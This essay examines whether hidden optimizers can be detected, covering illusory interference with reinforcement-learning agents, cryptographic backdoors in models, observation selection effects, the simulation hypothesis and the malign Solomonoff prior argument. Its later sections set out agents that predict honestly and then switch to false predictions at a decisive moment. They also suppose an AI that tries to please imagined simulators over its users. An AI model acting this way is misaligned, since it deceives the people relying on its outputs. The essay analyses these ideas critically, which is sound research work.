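A long record also makes small effects easier to detect. Because the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², an optimizer can stay equally hard to detect in a record 100 times as long only if its effect on each sample is a tenth as large. Its total effect can still be ten times as large. For example, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time produces about 10 extra heads in 100 tosses. Over 10,000 tosses, a biased coin is equally hard to detect if it lands heads 51% of the time, which produces about 100 extra heads.

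Franzmeyer and colleagues show how an optimizer can avoid much of this loss. Perfectly illusory interference left the distribution of their agents' observations unchanged but still took away much of the agents' reward. This was possible because the agents couldn't see their true situation or reward, and the damage was confined to those. An agent that could reliably see its own results could have noticed that it was failing.

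Even then, hiding limited the damage an adversary could do. In a small example with one decision, ordinary interference reduced the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, while perfectly illusory interference reduced it only to 1/6, because the adversary couldn't mislead the agent every time without changing how often each situation seemed to occur. The difference was much larger in the hopping task, where perfectly illusory interference did only 16% of the damage that ordinary interference did. The illusory adversary was also allowed to make larger changes to the observations, so a fair comparison might show an even larger difference. The four simulated tasks show that an optimizer can lose anywhere from almost none to most of its influence by hiding, but they don't show how much it would lose elsewhere.

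A cryptographic backdoor avoids this drawback differently, by having almost no effect until someone uses it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the altered inputs must be extremely rare among ordinary ones, or the bank would notice them in testing. The theorem protects the backdoor from inspection of the model, but it doesn't hide the consequences of using it. If enough customers bought approvals, the bank could notice more of its borrowers failing to repay.

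## What if the optimizer controls or filters everything the observer sees?

More data usually makes an optimizer easier to detect, but it may not help if all the data have passed through the same filter or if the optimizer produces everything the observer sees.

### Filters that imitate an optimizer

In a 1939 book, the physicist Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life with a net that has a two-inch mesh. After many catches, he concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. His measurements are correct, and more catches will only make him more confident, but the two-inch minimum comes from his net. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, because how he collects data limits what data he can get.

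The philosopher Elliott Sober analysed a similar example using likelihoods. Suppose we catch 20 fish in a lake, all longer than ten inches. Either all the fish in the lake are that long, or only half of them are. If the net caught fish at random, this catch would be about a million times more likely under the first hypothesis than under the second. But if shorter fish slip through the net, the catch is certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A few fish from a finer net could settle the question, but the ratio would stay at 1 however many more we caught with the same net.

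A filter can also make an undirected history look directed. If 1,024 investors each guess at random every year for ten years whether the market will rise or fall, about one of them will be right every time. If only investors with perfect records write memoirs, their readers will see what looks like skill.

The effect can be just as strong in genetics. Suppose 10 of the 100 copies of a gene in a population are a neutral allele. On average, drift leaves its frequency at 10%. But suppose a biologist studies only alleles that eventually became fixed, which excludes nine out of ten alleles like this one. The Wright–Fisher model implies that the remaining ones rise by an average of 0.9 percentage points in the next generation, almost the same as an allele with a 10% selective advantage. A test that uses ordinary drift as its null model will therefore produce too many false positives, and adding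 more fixed alleles to the study will only make the evidence for selection look stronger. The biologist can correct for this by applying the same filter to simulated drift, but only if they know what the filter was.

### When the filter acts on the observer

Some filters determine whether there is an observer at all. Physicists have calculated that if certain constants of nature had been slightly different, life as we know it could not exist. According to the fine-tuning argument, this is evidence of a designer, because constants that allow life are likely if a designer who wanted life chose them and unlikely if they arose by chance.

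Sober objected that our existence acts like the fishing net. Nobody could observe constants that rule out observers. Given that we exist, we were certain to find constants that allow life, whether or not anybody chose them, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

The standard reply is a story about a firing squad, which the philosopher John Leslie made well known. In one version, twelve expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, so by Sober's reasoning his survival is no evidence about whether they missed on purpose. But if each marksman misses by accident 1% of the time, the chance of twelve accidental misses is 1 in 10²⁴, so the prisoner should suspect a plot to save him.

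It doesn't seem to help Sober that the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have worked out his chances then, whereas nobody was around before the constants of nature took their values. You would also suspect a plot if you learned that a firing squad had missed your mother before you were conceived.

The net is a poor comparison because it would have brought up long fish under either hypothesis, but the prisoner would almost certainly not have been there to observe anything if the marksmen had been trying to kill him. His survival is therefore evidence that they were not, and Sober leaves this evidence out by taking his survival as given.

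This answers the objection to the form of the fine-tuning argument, but it doesn't necessarily establish the conclusion. We know how often marksmen miss and why they might miss deliberately, but we don't know how probable the physical constants were without a designer or what a designer would have wanted.

### Could physicists detect a simulation?

Anyone running a simulated world would control everything its inhabitants observe. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we should take seriously the possibility that we live in one, unless we are confident that advanced civilisations are extremely rare or hardly ever simulate their ancestors. If neither is true, simulated people could vastly outnumber everyone else. His argument relies on base rates and doesn't identify any sign of simulation in what we observe. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom puts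 the probability that we are simulated at around 20%.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, looked for physical signs that our universe is a simulation. Physicists simulate regions of space a few times the width of a proton by replacing continuous space with a grid of points. If our universe were simulated on a cubic grid, particles moving along the edges of the cubes would behave differently from particles moving diagonally. The difference would be tiny at ordinary energies but would grow as particles approached a maximum energy set by the spacing of the grid.

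The best place to look is therefore the most energetic cosmic rays, which are particles that reach Earth from space. Even without a grid, physicists expect few of them above a certain energy, because they lose energy by colliding with faint radiation left over from the early universe. Observations show a decline near that energy, so any grid must be fine enough to let particles reach it. Beane and colleagues calculated that the grid's spacing can be at most about a trillionth of the width of a proton. If the spacing were close to this limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly from different directions, in a pattern that reflected the cubes. If it were much smaller, the collisions would leave too few particles with enough energy to reveal the grid.

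Sources disagree about the energy at which the decline should begin. Beane and colleagues give 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, gives about 5 × 10¹⁹. The disagreement makes little difference to the limit on the grid, because that limit is rough and corresponds to about 10²⁰ electronvolts, between the two figures.

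The study also assumes that the simulators use the method that takes the least computation, without the corrections that physicists often add today. This method would slightly change the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Beane and colleagues used this effect to set a separate limit on the grid, about 3,000 times weaker than the one from cosmic rays. They concede that probably only the earliest simulations would be so crude. Better methods would hide most of the signs, although any rigid grid would still limit how much energy a particle can have.

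Even a clear cubic pattern would not prove that anybody had programmed the universe, because space might have a grid structure without a programmer. If physicists find no pattern, they can rule out only a coarse grid.

### Simulations without flaws

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) considers simulators who make no mistakes. If a computer with enough time and memory could calculate the result of any measurement we might make, as many physicists believe, then no experiment can rule out that our universe is the output of a program. The simulators could even run the program in encrypted form. Its workings would then look like random noise to anyone without the key, but life inside it would seem normal.

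This doesn't conflict with the search for a grid, because careless simulators might leave signs that careful ones would avoid. If the simulation is perfect, every observation is equally probable with or without it, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however much data we collect.

Wolpert also proves that some universes could contain a computer that simulates the whole universe, including the computer. The simulation would have to lag behind the original, but the inhabitants could not determine by experiment which of the two they were in. They might be both the simulators and the simulated. Wolpert argues that this makes it hard to assign a probability to being in a simulation, because it is unclear how many copies of each person to count.

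He also shows that no general procedure can determine, for every possible universe, whether it can simulate itself. From results like this, he concludes that we can never be sure we are not in a self-simulation that will stop being accurate at some future time. This conclusion goes further than the mathematics, which rules out a single method for all universes but not an answer about a particular one.

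*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) claims that our universe is definitely not a simulation, because a complete theory of physics would include truths that no algorithm can establish. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) correctly replies that this limits what we can know about a universe, not what a computer can run. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, runs on any laptop, even though no algorithm can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever die out. To show that a computer could not simulate our universe, physicists would have to find a natural process that does something no ordinary computer can do.

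### Trusting evidence from inside

If we are in a simulation, our knowledge of physics and computers comes from inside it. The simulators' world might have different physics, and we would have no direct evidence of what their computers could do. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument, which relies on our knowledge of computing to show that vast numbers of simulated people are possible.

Birch (2013), in *On the 'simulation argument' and selective scepticism*, objects that the simulation argument requires us to trust some of our evidence and doubt the rest without a good reason. It assumes that we have good evidence about the physical limits of computation but not about what we are made of. If we can trust our evidence about what computers can do, we should also trust our evidence that we have brains made of living cells. Birch considers two ways of repairing the argument and finds that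 neither preserves its conclusion. He accepts that such selective scepticism might be reasonable in unusual circumstances, but not in ours.

One could reply that we are probably simulated whether or not our evidence about computing is reliable. If it is reliable, most people like us are simulated, so we probably are too. If it is unreliable because we live in a simulation, then we are certainly simulated. But the evidence could also be wrong for ordinary reasons, in which case simulated people might be rare or impossible.

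A better version of the argument starts by assuming that we are not simulated, so our evidence is as good as it seems. If that evidence implies that simulated people will vastly outnumber everyone else, then it is surprising that we are not among them, and the assumption looks doubtful. This version treats all our evidence alike, so it avoids Birch's objection. But we can observe only one world, and to turn this doubt into a probability that we are simulated, we would need to know how common simulations are across all the worlds we might be living in.

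### The malign prior argument

A hidden optimizer might also influence an observer through the observer's own method of reasoning. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised rule for predicting any sequence of data. It combines the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program 20 bits shorter than another therefore gets about a million times as much weight. This weighting makes precise the idea that we should prefer simple explanations. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the prior has the same two drawbacks as Kolmogorov complexity: it depends on the choice of programming language, and no program can compute it.

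*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* traces another worry to a 2016 blog post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because some of the programs it gives weight to could contain agents who manipulate its predictions.

1. Somebody gives the predictor a camera's record so far and uses its predictions to make an important decision.
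2. The program we would want it to rely on simulates our universe and reads out the camera's signal. The laws of physics may be short, but specifying where the camera is and how to read it takes many more bits.
3. Other short programs simulate different universes with simple laws. The prior doesn't penalise slow programs, so intelligent life has as long as it needs to evolve in these universes and spread.
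4. Some of the inhabitants discover that a short program could produce their universe. They realise that anyone elsewhere who uses the Solomonoff prior will give that program weight.
5. They work out who might use such a predictor for important decisions, and which parts of their own universe the program might read out as its prediction.
6. They make those parts match the camera's record, so that their program keeps its weight. At a decisive moment, they switch to a false prediction that serves their own goals.

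Both programs make the same predictions until the switch, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. The predictor will give more weight to whichever is shorter.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) explains why a roundabout program could be the shorter one. In a version of the programming language Python where every character outside quotation marks had to be typed ten times, the shortest way to write a long program would be to put ordinary Python code in quotation marks and run it with one command. Similarly, the shortest description of the camera's record might be a program that runs another universe whose inhabitants find that record.

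Xu guesses that it would take about 16 bytes to specify the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading the output. The data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes. The inhabitants could also concentrate on people whose programming language makes their universe especially simple, perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion, and on the one decision in a thousand that matters. That would multiply their influence on those decisions by 10⁹ to 10¹², which is worth 30 to 40 bits.

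These numbers are very speculative. The 16 bytes allow a starting pattern of only eight cells by eight, and nobody has shown that any pattern of that size leads to intelligent life. Xu allows a range of up to 1,000 bytes, but the conclusion depends on which of the two programs is shorter and by how much, and nobody has calculated that.

### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and then cheat without needing more instructions than one that is always honest, because it contains only the laws of a universe whose inhabitants decide to cheat. Groups with opposing goals would not necessarily cancel each other out, because one very simple universe might have most of the influence. Groups with equal influence could also each act with a small probability, so that they rarely interfered with each other.

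*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises the more serious problem that the inhabitants can't see what their program outputs. For every program that outputs a 1 in some situation, there is an equally simple one that outputs a 0. In the post's example, the inhabitants know almost everything about the machine that runs their universe except its 80 output instructions. Each instruction could be any of three things, so however intelligent the inhabitants are, they can only guess among 3⁸⁰, or about 10³⁸, equally likely possibilities.

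Christiano answered that the intended program has the same difficulty, because hardly any way of reading data out of our universe would pick out one particular camera. Agents who want their message to be read could write it in many places at once, for example in huge patterns of matter or extremely energetic events, so they should have a better chance than a camera whose builders weren't trying to be read. This is a good answer, because the agents' program only has to do better than the intended one. It is less convincing about why they would bother, since they would never find out whether they had succeeded. Christiano suggested that the probability of their trying might be only 1%, which would put their program at a disadvantage of just 7 bits.

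The critic also argues that a short program could get the same advantage without containing agents who have a reason to cheat. The inhabitants do well because they aim at data that matter for important decisions, and the program could aim at such data directly. Christiano thinks this would make the program longer, because it would have to simulate other programs. The critic replies that the agents have to do that too. Neither has a calculation that would settle the matter.

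A mathematical guarantee also supports the prior. If a computable process generates the data, the prior's predictions eventually become about as good as those of the best program, and programs that make false predictions lose their weight. But the guarantee limits only the total error, not when the errors happen, and a single error could do serious harm if a great deal depends on it. The guarantee can also fail if the predictions affect the data, as they may when people act on them.

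A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Cole Wyeth, 2025) says that Christiano's argument may not apply to any real system, since nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior. The commenter adds that the argument might fail if somebody tried to state it formally. Wyeth gives the argument some credence but still has many reservations. The prior doesn't account for the predictor being part of the world, and Wyeth thinks this mistake could leave the prior open to manipulation.

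A predictor could also give less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This should help, because evolving a civilisation takes a great deal of computation, but Xu notes that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate. Another suggestion is to choose the programming language using precise details of history that outsiders would need a lot of computation to simulate. This would not stop outsiders with enough computing power.

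According to a review under Xu's post, the danger extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. Suppose people consult a powerful AI about a momentous decision, and the AI looks for the simplest explanation of its own observations. That explanation has to cover both how the world works and why the AI is in such an unusual position. The AI might conclude that somebody is simulating it to influence the decision, and then try to please these imagined simulators.

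Another commenter suggested that an AI could stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflicted. The reviewer replied that an AI that stopped at every small conflict would never do anything, and one that tolerated small conflicts would still be vulnerable, because the simulation hypothesis could look astronomically more probable to it than the truth. The commenter said it was hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument. The reviewer answered that this might change if the simulation hypothesis explained details of physics that nothing else could, such as the exact values of certain constants. That would be a good reason for more confidence, but nobody has such an explanation. Without one, an AI that saw a 5% chance that the argument was unsound should keep that doubt, however large a likelihood ratio it calculated within the argument.
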